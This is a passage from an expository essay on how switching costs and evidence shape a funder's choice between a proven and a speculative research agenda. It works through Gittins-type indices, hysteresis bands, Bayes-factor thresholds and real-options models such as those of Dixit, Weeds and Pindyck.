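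| Problems | Largest average shortfall of the pair | Shortfall as a share of the plain Gittins rule's |
|---|---|---|
| Two projects of ten states, same cost | below 0.25% | below 40% |
| Two projects, different costs, β = 0.9 | about 0.2% | up to about 35% |
| Two projects, cost depends on the state | below 0.14% | below 4% |
| Three projects of eight states, same cost | below 0.3% | similar to two projects |

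In the main experiment, the shortfall was zero at c = 0, rose to its maximum at a cost of about 0.3, and fell back to zero at about 0.9. At c = 0, both scores are the Gittins index, which is optimal. When the cost is high enough, the optimal policy is to choose one project and stay with it, so the funder needs to know only what each project is worth if it runs for ever, which can be calculated separately for each project. The switching index gives the same ranking, because at a high cost its best stopping rule is never to stop. It then equals the project's average yearly reward, with later years discounted, minus c(1−β). The two scores can therefore fall short of the optimal policy only at intermediate costs, where the funder still switches sometimes and has to consider the cost of coming back.

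These figures are encouraging, but the random projects differed greatly from research agendas. In a randomly filled table with ten states, each state has on average a one in ten chance of coming next, so a project in a good state usually leaves it after a year. Over several years, the project's output will be close to its average wherever it starts. This probably explains why a cost of 0.9 of one period's reward was enough to stop all switching. The result of a research trial lasts much longer. In the one-trial examples, where success or failure is permanent, the pair's mistakes cost the funder about 2, 4 and nearly 10 per cent.

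The design of the main experiment may also have favoured the pair. Niño-Mora assumed both projects were idle at the start, but the example in the previous subsection shows that the pair can be right for a fresh start and wrong for a funder with an incumbent. He found that the shortfall grew with the discount factor, but he did not test values above 0.9, an effective horizon of ten years. The averages do not show how much the pair lost in the worst of the 100 problems.

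### Switching curves for agendas that run down

Some simpler problems have exact solutions. *Optimal hysteresis for a class of deterministic deteriorating two-armed bandit problem* (Hongler and Dusonchet, 2004) uses switching curves to describe the optimal policy for two arms that deteriorate in a known way. The curves lie on a graph of one arm's current reward against the other's. If switching is free and each arm's reward falls as someone works on it, the funder should always work on the arm with the higher reward, so the boundary is the diagonal. With a switching cost there are two boundaries, one for leaving each arm, and the area between them is the hysteresis band.

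The pair of indices shows roughly where such a curve lies. Suppose that two agendas each yield 1 in their first year, and that an agenda's yearly output falls by 10 per cent with each year of work on it. If switching is free, the funder should alternate between them. Now suppose that β = 0.9, c = 1 and one agenda is already in use. The continuation index of a declining agenda is its next year's output, since including later years would only lower the average. The untouched agenda has a switching index of 0.593, based on a run of five years.

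The funder should therefore stay with the first agenda while its next year's output is above 0.593, which is the case for five years. The pair favours staying throughout this time, so staying is optimal by Asawa and Teneketzis's theorem. In the sixth year the first agenda would yield 0.590 and the pair favours a switch, but the theorem does not establish whether waiting longer would be optimal.

Repeating the calculation for other values traces out the rest of the curve:

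| First-year output of the idle agenda | Stay at least while the current agenda yields more than |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |

The switching cost is the same in every row, so it matters more when there is less output to gain. If the idle agenda would yield 2, the funder should stay with the current one until its yield has fallen to at least 73 per cent of that level, or 40 per cent if the idle agenda would yield 0.5.

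For problems without an exact solution, Hongler and Dusonchet (2006) proposed a scheduling rule that also gives each project two indices. They designed it for set-up costs, set-up delays or both. They consider hysteresis zones essential whenever set-up has a cost.

### When switching takes time

Changing direction often takes time as well as money. In *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties II* (2007), Niño-Mora lists sources of delay when a project starts, such as laying the groundwork, building infrastructure and training workers. During the delay the project earns nothing, and the decision-maker cannot work on anything else.

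To include a delay in the switching index, let φ be the discount that applies over the delay. For a fixed delay of d years, φ is β^d. The delay postpones every reward from the new arm, so the expected discounted reward is multiplied by φ. The time spent waiting goes into the denominator:

**switching index = highest value of (φ × reward − c) ÷ ((1−φ)/(1−β) + φ × time)**

Here "reward" and "time" are the expected discounted totals from the end of the delay until stopping. For the one-trial agenda with x = 0.5 and β = 0.9, a delay of one year and no other cost gives an index of 4.5/5.95, or 0.756. A delay of two years gives 0.637. The continuation index remains 0.909 because an agenda already in use needs no start-up.

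If entering the sure payoff takes just as long, setting the value of staying equal to the value of moving gives the band, as before. The band runs from 0.708 to 1.010 with a one-year delay in each direction, and from 0.575 to 1.122 with a two-year delay.

Unlike a fixed cost, the loss from a delay depends on the quality of the new arm, so a funder loses more by waiting for a better agenda. If an agenda is sure to pay a every year, a one-year delay loses exactly a. Delaying an agenda that makes losses would be an advantage because it postpones them, so Niño-Mora has to assume that rewards are never negative when he extends his results to delays. Under that assumption, an arm in use never scores lower than the same arm when idle. He reports that the pair remained close to optimal in experiments with delays.

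### Risk aversion

These results all assume that the funder cares only about the expected total. Malekipirbazari extends the pair to decision-makers who also dislike bad outcomes, keeping the two ratios but replacing the expected values with a measure of risk. One such measure is the expected cost plus a penalty. The penalty is the average amount by which the cost exceeds its expected value, multiplied by a weight κ between 0 and 1. Outcomes that are better than expected do not reduce the penalty. When κ is 0, the scores are the same as Asawa and Teneketzis's.

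For the one-trial agenda with x = 0.5, β = 0.9 and c = 1, his definitions give these scores:

| Weight on risk (κ) | Switching index | Continuation index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.727 | 0.909 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.229 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.769 | 0.308 |

Risk aversion makes the agenda less attractive whether or not it is in use, but it lowers the switching index more. In this example, a cautious funder should therefore be slower to start the agenda and should leave it for a smaller sure payoff, and the band between the thresholds for starting and leaving is wider.

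Malekipirbazari argues that no index can be optimal in every problem with risk aversion and switching costs, as Banks and Sundaram proved for risk-neutral decision-makers. In his experiments, his pair of indices achieved on average close to 99 per cent of optimal performance when switching costs and risk aversion were high. However, Asawa and Teneketzis's guarantee about staying does not carry over, because their proof relies on the Gittins index being optimal when switching is free, and under risk aversion it is not. A cautious funder whose incumbent has the higher score therefore has good evidence, but no proof, that staying is optimal.

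## How strong must evidence be when it comes only from doing the work?

The hysteresis band, so far a range of payoffs, can also be a range of beliefs. This is often more useful, because a funder may know roughly what an established agenda yields without knowing whether the alternative works at all.

Suppose a funder can choose between a proven agenda that pays 0.8 a year for certain and a speculative one-trial agenda that pays 1 a year if it works. The funder's credence that the speculative agenda works is x, and the funder can learn more only through work on that agenda. The discount factor is β = 0.9.

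### From payoffs to credences

Putting a payoff of 0.8 into the indifference formulas from the proof that no index is optimal, and solving for x, gives three thresholds:

- With free switching, 0.8 = x/(0.1 + 0.9x), so the speculative agenda is worth having if the funder's credence is above 2/7, or 0.29.
- If entering either agenda costs c = 1, a funder on the proven agenda faces 0.8 = [x − 0.1(1.9 − 0.9x)]/(0.1 + 0.9x), and should leave only if its credence is above 27/37, or 0.73.
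- At the same cost, a funder on the speculative agenda faces 0.8 = x/(0.1 + 0.9x) + 0.1, and should drop it only if its credence is below 7/37, or 0.19.

A funder with a credence between 0.19 and 0.73 should stay where it is, whichever agenda that happens to be.

The thresholds depend on what the funder gains by running the trial if the agenda works and what it loses if the agenda fails. If x is the probability that the agenda works, the trial is worth running when x × gain is more than (1−x) × loss, or equivalently when x/(1−x) is more than loss/gain.

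With free switching, a success brings an extra 0.2 a year, which is worth 2 over an effective horizon of ten years. A failure loses one year of the proven agenda's output, or 0.8. The funder should therefore try the speculative agenda if x/(1−x) is above 0.8/2 = 0.4, which is the same as a credence above 2/7. The switching cost changes both amounts:

| Situation | Loss if the agenda fails | Gain if it works | Loss ÷ gain | Credence |
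|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free switching | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| On the proven agenda, c = 1 | 0.8 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.7 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| On the speculative agenda, c = 1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.233 | 0.19 |

In the second row, the funder pays 1 to enter the speculative agenda whether or not it works. If it fails, the funder pays another 1 to return a year later, a cost worth 0.9 today. In the third row, the funder can either pay 1 to leave immediately or run the trial. Running the trial avoids the cost of leaving if the agenda works and delays it by a year if the agenda fails, saving 0.1 in that case.

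The same ratio appears in statistics. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) considers a choice between two hypotheses, with one loss for wrongly rejecting the first and another for wrongly accepting it. The expected losses are equal when the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities equals the ratio of the two losses.

### Odds and Bayes factors

The quantity x/(1−x) is called the odds. A credence of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a credence of 0.75 means odds of 3. Odds are convenient here because evidence changes them by simple multiplication. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule:

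**odds after the evidence = Bayes factor × odds before the evidence**

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose an early result would appear with probability 0.6 if an agenda works and 0.2 if it doesn't. That result has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the agenda. A funder whose credence in the agenda was 0.25 had odds of 1/3. Seeing the result multiplies those odds by 3, which brings them to 1 and the credence to 0.5.

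With free switching, the funder needs odds of 0.4 to adopt the speculative agenda. With c = 1, the funder needs odds of 2.7. Starting from the same prior odds, it therefore needs a Bayes factor 6.75 times as large to justify the move.

If a funder is already pursuing the speculative agenda, the switching cost lowers the odds at which it should leave from 0.4 to 0.233. The evidence against the agenda must therefore be stronger by a factor of 0.4/0.233, or about 1.7.

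### Why adopting takes more evidence than abandoning

The same cost has a much larger effect on the decision to adopt because the funder may have to pay it twice. The cost of entering the speculative agenda and returning after a failure raises the loss from 0.8 to 2.7, a factor of about 3.4. The entry cost also halves the gain from a success, from 2 to 1. Multiplying these two effects gives the factor of 6.75.

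A funder already on the speculative agenda pays the switching cost at most once, whether it leaves now or after a failed trial. The gain therefore rises only from 2 to 3 and the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Together, these changes account for the factor of 1.7.

Banks and Sundaram also give a version of the adoption formula in which the two agendas have different entry costs, which isolates the effect of the return cost. If the proven agenda's team stayed together and the funder could return at no cost, the loss from a failed trial would be 1.8. The threshold would fall to odds of 1.8, or a credence of 0.64, and the extra evidence needed would fall to a factor of 4.5. If the team dispersed and rebuilding it cost 2, the loss would be 3.6, the threshold would rise to a credence of 0.78, and the extra evidence needed would rise to a factor of 9. Asawa and Teneketzis's switching index gives a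 threshold of 0.64 in all these cases, because it leaves out the return cost and the cost of entering the speculative agenda is always 1.

### How the cost and the horizon change the answer

Halving the switching cost to 0.5 more than halves the extra evidence needed to adopt. The loss from a failed trial is now 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.75 and the gain from a success is 1.5, so the threshold is a credence of 7/13. The threshold for dropping the agenda is 3/13. The table gives these results with some other values of c and β, again with a proven agenda that pays 0.8:

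| β | Effective horizon | c | Threshold with free switching | Adopt above | Drop below | Extra evidence to adopt | Extra evidence to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 years | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 1 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 6.75 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 18 times | 2.2 times |
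| 0.95 | 20 years | 1 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 4.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 years | 1 | 0.44 | never | 0.23 | no amount is enough | 2.7 times |

The evidence needed to adopt rises steeply as the switching cost c approaches 2, because 2 is the most the funder could gain from a success at β = 0.9. The evidence needed therefore depends on the switching cost relative to the possible gain. If the proven agenda paid 0.9 instead of 0.8, a success would gain the funder only 1 in total, and a switching cost of 1 would be too high.

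In the last row, the shorter horizon rules out adoption. The advantage of 0.2 a year is worth only 0.2 × 5 = 1 over five years, which equals the entry cost. The formula gives a threshold of exactly 1, so even a funder who was certain that the speculative agenda works would gain nothing by moving to it. In general, however strong the evidence, a switch can be worthwhile only if the effective horizon is longer than c divided by the yearly advantage of a success, which here is 1/0.2 = 5 years. A funder already pursuing the speculative agenda may still be right to continue it, because leaving would also have a cost.

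A longer horizon lowers the credence needed to adopt, but does not remove the effect of the switching cost. At β = 0.99 the threshold is only 0.13, but the odds at that threshold are still 3.7 times what the funder would need if switching were free. This factor approaches 3.5 as β approaches 1. A longer horizon makes a success more valuable, but when a trial fails the funder still loses 0.8 in output and about 2 in switching costs, compared with 0.8 in total if switching were free.

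### When results take longer

A research agenda may need several years before anyone can tell whether it works. Suppose the speculative agenda's result appears only after three years and, if the agenda works, its output in those years was also worth 1 a year. With β = 0.9 and c = 1, a failure now loses three years of the proven agenda's output, so all the thresholds rise. The funder should adopt the speculative agenda only if its credence that the agenda works is above 0.80, and should drop it at the start if that credence is below 0.39. If switching were free, both thresholds would be 0.52.

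After two years without any result, the funder is one year from an answer, and the threshold for dropping the agenda is 0.19 again. A funder with a credence of 0.3 should therefore abandon the agenda at the start, but continue if it has already spent two years on it. The funder has learned nothing in those two years, but it now has to give up only one more year to find out, and this justifies continuing, not the money already spent.

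Evidence often accumulates gradually. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) works through an example with no switching cost. A safe arm always yields 0, while a risky arm yields 1 on average if it is good and −1 if it is bad. Each play of the risky arm gives one of three rewards, and each reward changes the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount: up one step, up two steps, or down one step. Because adding logarithms replaces multiplying Bayes factors, the player only has to keep a running total.

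The best policy is to play the risky arm until the total falls to a fixed cut-off, then switch to the safe arm permanently. The safe arm gives no information about the risky one, so the player's belief doesn't change after the switch. The player should keep playing the risky arm at some credences below one half, even though the next play is expected to lose money, because a run of good results could still show that the arm is worth keeping.

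This simple pattern can still hold with switching costs. *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs* studies a fixed number of trials divided between two options, one with a known chance of success and one with an unknown chance. It shows that the optimal plan still follows a stopping rule and still stays with a winner. However, the exact thresholds in the tables above apply only to an agenda that one trial settles. When evidence arrives gradually, the funder can leave after the first few bad results, so the value of continuing must be recalculated.

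### Is a high threshold mere conservatism?

The funder requires a credence of 0.73 before leaving a proven agenda because switching costs lower the expected value of trying the speculative one, not because the funder prefers the familiar. At a credence of 0.5, staying is worth 8 and trying the speculative agenda is worth 7.15. Without switching costs, trying it would be worth 8.6.

The switching cost favours the agenda a funder is already on, whether or not it is the safer one. As the previous section showed, at a credence of 0.5 a funder already on the speculative agenda should also stay with it. Even at a credence of 0.25, when a funder with no switching cost would choose the proven agenda, one already on the speculative agenda should run the trial.

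Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a check for status quo bias: someone who objects to both increasing and decreasing a quantity should explain why its present value is the best one. Our funder objects to moving in either direction, and its explanation is the switching cost, c. If that explanation is right, the band should shrink as c falls. At c = 0.1 the band runs only from 0.27 to 0.34, and at c = 0 it disappears. A funder that remained just as reluctant to switch at c = 0 would be showing a bias.

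The model also shows how large a switching cost a funder must be assuming to justify staying on the proven agenda. At a credence of 0.5, staying is right only if c is at least 0.41, or about five months of a working agenda's output. At a credence of 0.7, c must be at least 0.91, or about eleven months. A funder who stays should be able to say where a loss of that size would come from. A funder biased against change may still exaggerate its cost, but critics then have a specific number to dispute.

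Staying can be the right decision and still turn out badly. The funder with a credence of 0.5 never tries the speculative agenda, so it never learns whether the agenda works. There is an even chance that it does, in which case the funder gives up 0.2 a year permanently. Feldman and Spagat (1995), in *Optimal Learning with Costly Adjustment*, found this in a more general model of learning, in which even the smallest change of action has a substantial cost. An optimal decision-maker changes course only finitely many times, and may settle permanently on an action that yields much less than the best one, because the experiment that would have corrected the mistake costs more than its expected benefit.

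### Why no single Bayes factor can be the standard

Scientists have conventional labels for the strength of evidence. On a scale that Kass and Raftery adapt from Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor below 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 10 and 100 is strong, and one above 100 is decisive. It would be convenient if funders could agree to change direction whenever the evidence reached a set level, such as strong.

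But the Bayes factor that a funder needs depends on what it believed before. Here are the factors needed to justify moving from the proven agenda to the speculative one with β = 0.9:

| Credence before the evidence | Bayes factor needed, free switching | Bayes factor needed, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 24.3 |
| 0.02 | 19.6 | 132.3 |

When two funders face the same agendas and switching cost but hold different priors, one may be right to switch on evidence that barely deserves a mention while the other should wait for evidence that counts as decisive. In the last two rows, the switching cost multiplies the required strength of evidence by 6.75, but the requirement before that multiplication depends on the prior. Two funders may therefore agree on how strong a result is and still disagree about whether it justifies a switch.

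Agreeing on a standard for the final odds, instead of the Bayes factor, would solve only this part of the problem, because the odds must still exceed the ratio of loss to gain, which differs between decisions. Kass and Raftery call the labels a rough description of scientific practice and accept that their interpretation may depend on context. They cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should convict a defendant only if it makes the odds of guilt at least 1,000. For the speculative agenda at β = 0.9, the necessary odds range from 0.4 with no switching cost to 7.3 at c = 1.5, and at c = 2 no odds are high enough.

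*Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (Cohen, Henckel and colleagues, 2018) models someone who keeps a working estimate of an unknown quantity, incurs a fixed cost λ for each revision, and incurs a continuing penalty while the working estimate differs from the best estimate. When the cost is small, the best policy is to revise only when the gap reaches a certain number of standard deviations. This is a two-sided hypothesis test with the critical value set by the cost. In the simplest case, the critical value is (2λ/Γ)^(1/4), where Γ measures how steeply the penalty rises with the gap. Dividing the cost by 16 halves the critical value, and at zero cost every change in the best estimate justifies a revision.

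In this model, unlike in the funder's problem, information arrives whether or not the person acts. Even so, it shows that a fixed 5 per cent significance level would be right for only one ratio of λ to Γ. Cohen and colleagues also find that the critical value should be lower when the data are poor, because poor data move the best estimate slowly, which makes a revision less likely to be followed soon by the need for another.

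How strong the evidence must be also depends on the cost of getting more. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, consider a policymaker who can adopt a policy, reject it or pay for another study. They calculate the most the policymaker should pay for another study, using the worst case over possible policy effects instead of a prior. If two existing studies have the same p-value, this maximum is lower after the more precise one, because the effects still in doubt are smaller and a mistake would do less harm.

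They applied the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a rollout of $10 million and a follow-up study as precise as the original. The median break-even price for the follow-up was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000, and a follow-up costing $500,000 was worth running for only three programmes. These break-even prices leave out the benefits lost while waiting for the results, which they consider small for policies that will run for a long time. A funder who tries the speculative agenda can't ignore that loss, because each year of the trial gives up 0.8 from the proven agenda.

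## What changes when evidence also arrives from outside?

So far, the funder has learned about the speculative agenda only by supporting it. But other groups may be working on the same agenda, and the funder can read their results whichever agenda it supports. New AI models can also make an agenda more or less important. If the funder expects such news, it has a reason to wait, because next year it may know whether a switch is worth the cost.

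### One switching cost, two sources of news

In the example from the previous section, the proven agenda yields 0.8 a year, the speculative one yields 1 a year if it works, β is 0.9 and each switch costs 1. The funder is on the proven agenda and has credence x that the speculative one works. The funder decides now and again in a year.

If the funder moves now, it pays 1 and learns within a year whether the agenda works. A success is worth 10. After a failure the funder pays 1 to return to an agenda worth 8, and that 7 is worth 6.3 today. Moving now is therefore worth

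−1 + 10x + 6.3(1−x) = 5.3 + 3.7x.

The value of staying depends on where the news comes from. If only the funder's own work can settle the question, a year on the proven agenda teaches it nothing, and staying is worth 8. Now suppose that another group will publish a conclusive result within the year. The funder can collect 0.8 in the meantime and then move only if the agenda works, which is worth

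0.8 + 0.9[9x + 8(1−x)] = 8 + 0.9x.

At a credence of 0.8, moving now is worth 8.26. A funder who can learn only from its own work should move, because staying is worth only 8. With the same credence and switching cost, a funder who expects the outside result should wait, because waiting is worth 8.72.

The same calculation for a funder already on the speculative agenda gives the other end of the band:

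| When the funder learns whether the speculative agenda works | Adopt it above | Drop it below | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (one permanent choice) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| In a year, but only by working on it | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| In a year, from outside | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The first row shows the band that the switching cost creates by itself. When the funder can learn only from its own work, both thresholds fall, because a year on the speculative agenda now also provides information. Compared with the first row, outside news raises the threshold for switching to the speculative agenda and lowers the threshold for leaving it. In both cases the funder waits because it might otherwise pay to switch and then pay again to return. A funder on the speculative agenda can still leave a little earlier than in the second row (at 0.25 instead of 0.19), since it will learn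 the answer even after it has left.

The credence needed to move now also depends on when the outside result will arrive. If it is certain to arrive in n years, waiting for it is worth 8 + 0.9ⁿx. The credence needed is 0.93 for a result due in two years, 0.87 for five years and 0.81 for ten, and it approaches 0.73 as the wait gets longer.

Most outside results are less conclusive than this. Suppose the coming result is the early one from the previous section, which is positive with probability 0.6 if the agenda works and 0.2 if it doesn't. At a credence of 0.8, waiting a year for it is worth 8.33, slightly more than the 8.26 from moving now. At a credence of 0.9, the funder should not wait, because the result could not change its decision. Even a negative result would leave its credence at 0.82, above the 0.73 it needs to move, so waiting would only delay the gain.

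### Dixit's model of entry and exit

In "Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty" (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit models a firm that receives news continuously. The firm can produce one unit a year at a running cost of w and sell it at a price P. The price follows a random walk in percentage terms, so each percentage change is independent of earlier ones. The firm pays k to enter the market and l to leave it, and it sees the price whether or not it is producing. For a funder, P would be the value of an agenda's yearly output and w the value of what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

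An idle firm earns nothing but still has value, because it can enter later if the price rises. The value of an active firm is its expected profit plus the value of being able to leave if the price falls. When the firm enters, it trades the option to enter for the option to leave, and when it leaves, it does the reverse. Each option's value depends on the other's, so Dixit had to solve for both together.

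The solution is a pair of trigger prices. An idle firm enters when the price rises to the upper trigger, P_H, and an active firm leaves when the price falls to the lower one, P_L. A firm that expected today's price to last would enter at w + rk, which covers the running cost w plus interest at rate r on the entry cost k, and would leave at w − rl. In Dixit's model, P_H is higher than w + rk and P_L is lower than w − rl.

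A short argument shows why. Let F be the value of being active minus the value of being idle at a given price. F can never exceed k, because an idle firm could always pay k and become active. So as the price rises towards P_H, F climbs to k and levels off there. If the price has no trend, F also satisfies

rF = P − w + ½σ²P²F″,

where σ is the yearly volatility of the price and F″ measures how F curves. The equation equates the return on being active with current profit plus the expected gain from price movements. At P_H, F equals k and curves downwards, so the last term is negative and P_H − w must be more than rk. At P_L, F equals −l and curves upwards, so P_L must be below w − rl.

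*'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) solves a version of Dixit's model with a running cost of 1, an entry cost of 0.5, no exit cost, an interest rate of 5 per cent and price volatility of 20 per cent a year. If the firm expected the price to stay constant, it would enter at 1.025 and leave at 1.00. In Dixit's model it enters at 1.31 and leaves at 0.80. Even though leaving is free, the firm should accept a loss of up to a fifth of its running cost, because the price may recover and returning would cost 0.5.

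A higher entry cost widens the band even if the price is steadier. With an entry cost of 4, an interest rate of 2.5 per cent and a volatility of 10 per cent, the same equations give an entry trigger of 1.47 and an exit trigger of 0.77. A firm that expected a constant price would use 1.10 and 1.00.

### Why a small cost gives a wide band

Suppose the price is a distance h from the point where the firm breaks even, and the firm is in the wrong state, either idle when production would pay or active at a loss. It loses about h a year. But a price that typically moves by s in a year takes about h²/s² years to wander a distance h, so the loss may well disappear after about that long. The amount at stake is therefore about h³/s², and a switch is worthwhile only when this exceeds the cost. For small costs, a fuller calculation gives

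**width of the band ≈ (6s²(k + l))^(1/3).**

For Weeds's example, this approximation gives a band 0.49 wide, close to the exact 0.51. Because the width varies with the cube root of the cost, a cost a thousand times smaller makes the band only ten times narrower. An entry cost of 0.0005, with yearly interest of 0.000025, still gives a band about 0.05 wide. In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, Dixit (1991) developed such approximations to explain why even slightly irreversible decisions lead to substantial hysteresis.

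In the one-trial agenda, by contrast, the width of the payoff band was proportional to the switching cost, so a cost a thousand times smaller made the band a thousand times narrower. A funder can therefore ignore a trivial switching cost if it learns only from its own work, but not if it expects a steady flow of outside news.

*Re-Interpreting the Failure of Foreign Exchange Market Efficiency Tests* (Baldwin, 1990) applies the cube-root rule to a trader who moves money between dollar and sterling deposits. Baldwin reports a band 5.7 percentage points wide for a trading cost of 0.1 per cent, and 2.7 points wide for a cost of 0.01 per cent. The formula above gives narrower bands for his inputs, about 1.7 and 0.8 points, so his figures may be too high. In both calculations, cutting the cost by 90 per cent only roughly halves the width of the band.

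### Setbacks that last and setbacks that fade

In Dixit's model, price changes have no tendency to reverse, but many real setbacks fade. Baldwin's 1989 paper *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the analysis to a broad class of processes, including ones in which changes fade. He finds that the band still tends to widen as sunk costs rise. The effect of volatility depends on the process, so more uncertainty does not always mean more waiting, despite the common claim that it does.

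He also finds that more persistent shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave and narrow the band for marginal ones. For example, suppose two agendas are normally worth the same, but the incumbent's output falls short by 0.5 this year. If the shortfall halves every year, its discounted total at β = 0.9 is 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or 0.91. If it shrinks by only a tenth each year, the total is 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or 2.63. With a switching cost of 1, and ignoring any later shocks, the funder should stay in the first case and leave in the second.

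Two agendas can therefore have equally bad years and deserve different treatment. An agenda's output will probably recover after a year lost to a failed hire or a shortage of computing power, but it is likely to stay lower permanently if a result has refuted one of the agenda's central assumptions.

### When a discovery ends the project

Dixit's firm can keep producing indefinitely, but a research project may end when it succeeds. Weeds models a firm with no competitors that pays a running cost for a constant chance of a discovery. When it makes a discovery, the firm immediately sells the patent for its current market value, which follows a random walk whether or not the firm is doing research. The firm can pause its research but must pay the set-up cost again to resume.

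In her main example, the discovery takes two years of research on average and the set-up cost is half a year's running costs. She scales the value of the patent so that research breaks even at a value of 1, ignoring the set-up cost. The interest rate, volatility and exit cost are the same as in her version of Dixit's model. The firm should start research only when the patent's value reaches 2.36, and should stop when it falls to 1.06. It therefore abandons a project that is still expected to make a profit, which Weeds calls "reverse hysteresis".

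The firm stops early because a discovery uses up its one chance to sell. If the discovery came in a poor market, the firm would have to accept a low price, whereas pausing keeps open the chance of a better one later. This effect raises the triggers for both starting and stopping. The set-up cost also raises the starting trigger, but it lowers the stopping trigger. With no set-up cost, both triggers would be 1.54. As the set-up cost rises, the stopping trigger falls, eventually below the break-even point, as in Dixit's model. If discovery is very slow, the firm is very unlikely to use up its chance to sell, and Weeds's triggers approach Dixit's.

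How far this applies to a safety funder depends on how much is lost when a result comes early. Weeds's firm receives the market value on the day of discovery and nothing afterwards. A funder who wants people to use a result usually loses little if it comes early, since the result can wait until someone needs it. That largely removes the reason for stopping early, so Dixit's lower exit trigger is the better guide. Weeds also assumes that the firm knows its chance of discovery. The firm therefore learns nothing about whether the project is feasible from years without a discovery, although for a real agenda such years would be evidence against it.

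### A band of inaction as a hypothesis test

A random walk is a reasonable model of something that keeps changing, such as how much an agenda's output would matter. It is a poorer model of beliefs about a fixed fact, such as whether the agenda's central method works, because each new result moves the best estimate less as evidence accumulates.

The model from Cohen and colleagues, in which each revision of a working estimate has a fixed cost, covers this case. Their appendix shows in a simple setting why the best policy looks like a statistical test. A person watches a series of trials that each succeed or fail, and estimates the success rate. After t trials, the best estimate has a standard error of σ/√t, where σ is now the standard deviation of a single trial. Each revision costs λ, and after every trial the person incurs a penalty of γ times the squared gap between the working estimate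 and the best one.

Suppose the person revises whenever the gap reaches b. Each new trial moves the best estimate by about σ/t, so the gap takes about (bt/σ)² trials to reach b. Revisions therefore cost about λσ²/(b²t²) per trial. The penalty averages γb²/6, because the gap spends more time near zero than near the edges of the band. The sum of the two is smallest when

**b = (6λ/γ)^(1/4) × √(σ/t).**

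The band narrows in proportion to 1/√t, as a confidence interval does, so the policy amounts to a test at a fixed significance level. The band's width grows with the fourth root of the switching cost here, and with the cube root in Dixit's model, because the penalty here grows with the square of the gap, while the loss to Dixit's firm is proportional to the gap.

The equivalence holds only under certain conditions:

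- The unknown quantity is constant. If it changes over time, no single significance level is right throughout.
- News arrives at the same rate whatever the working estimate is.
- The penalty is smooth and smallest when the gap is zero.
- The cost of a revision is fixed and small.

Because of the last condition, the approximation is poor at the strict significance levels that researchers normally use. According to the formula, someone who has just revised after t trials will next revise after about z²t more, where z is the critical value of the test. For the usual 5 per cent test, z is 1.96, so someone who has just revised after 100 trials would see about 384 more before revising again. By then each trial moves the best estimate much less than the calculation assumed. The approximation is better at z = 0.5, when the next revision comes after about 25 more trials, but a test with that critical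 value rejects a true hypothesis 62 per cent of the time.

The second condition is the hardest for a funder to meet. A funder who publishes a ranking of agendas and reads everyone's results comes close, since changing the ranking doesn't affect what other groups find, but a funder whose grants produce most of the evidence does not.

### Which kind of news does a research agenda get?

In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992), Pindyck separates uncertainty that only working on a project can resolve from uncertainty that changes whether or not anyone works on it. He calls the first kind "technical uncertainty" and gives the cost of inputs, such as labour and materials, as his example of the second. He illustrates the difference with two small projects.

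The first project costs 1 to start. There is a one-half probability that this finishes it; otherwise, finishing it costs another 4. The completed project is worth 2.8. The firm should start at once because it can stop if the project needs the second stage, which makes starting worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.4. If the firm had to finish the project, the expected cost would be 3, more than the project is worth, and it should not start.

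The second project costs 3 today and is worth 3.2, so starting now brings a profit of 0.2. Next year it will cost either 2 or 4, with equal probability, whatever the firm does. If the firm waits and starts only if the cost falls, its expected profit is 0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6, with the interest rate set to zero, as Pindyck does here. The firm should therefore delay this project even though it is already profitable, while it should start the first project even though it looks unprofitable.

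Pindyck built on *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981), in which Roberts and Weitzman derived rules for funding research that the funder can review at every stage. According to Pindyck, they found that the early stages can be worth funding even when the whole project has a negative expected value.

Aggregate spending is at least consistent with this distinction. In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, Crouzet and Eberly (2026) observe that investment in equipment and buildings rises and falls sharply with the economy, while investment in research and development does so only mildly. They show that uncertainty could explain the difference by delaying investment that is costly to reverse and encouraging investment that produces information. But high switching costs could also keep research spending steady, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for their explanation.

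A research agenda usually faces both sorts of uncertainty. Whether a new way of supervising AI models works is mostly a technical question, and someone has to try the method to find out. How much the method will be needed, and how much it will cost to test, depends partly on the models that companies release. A funder that waits can learn about the need, but it will learn whether the method works only if someone else tests it.

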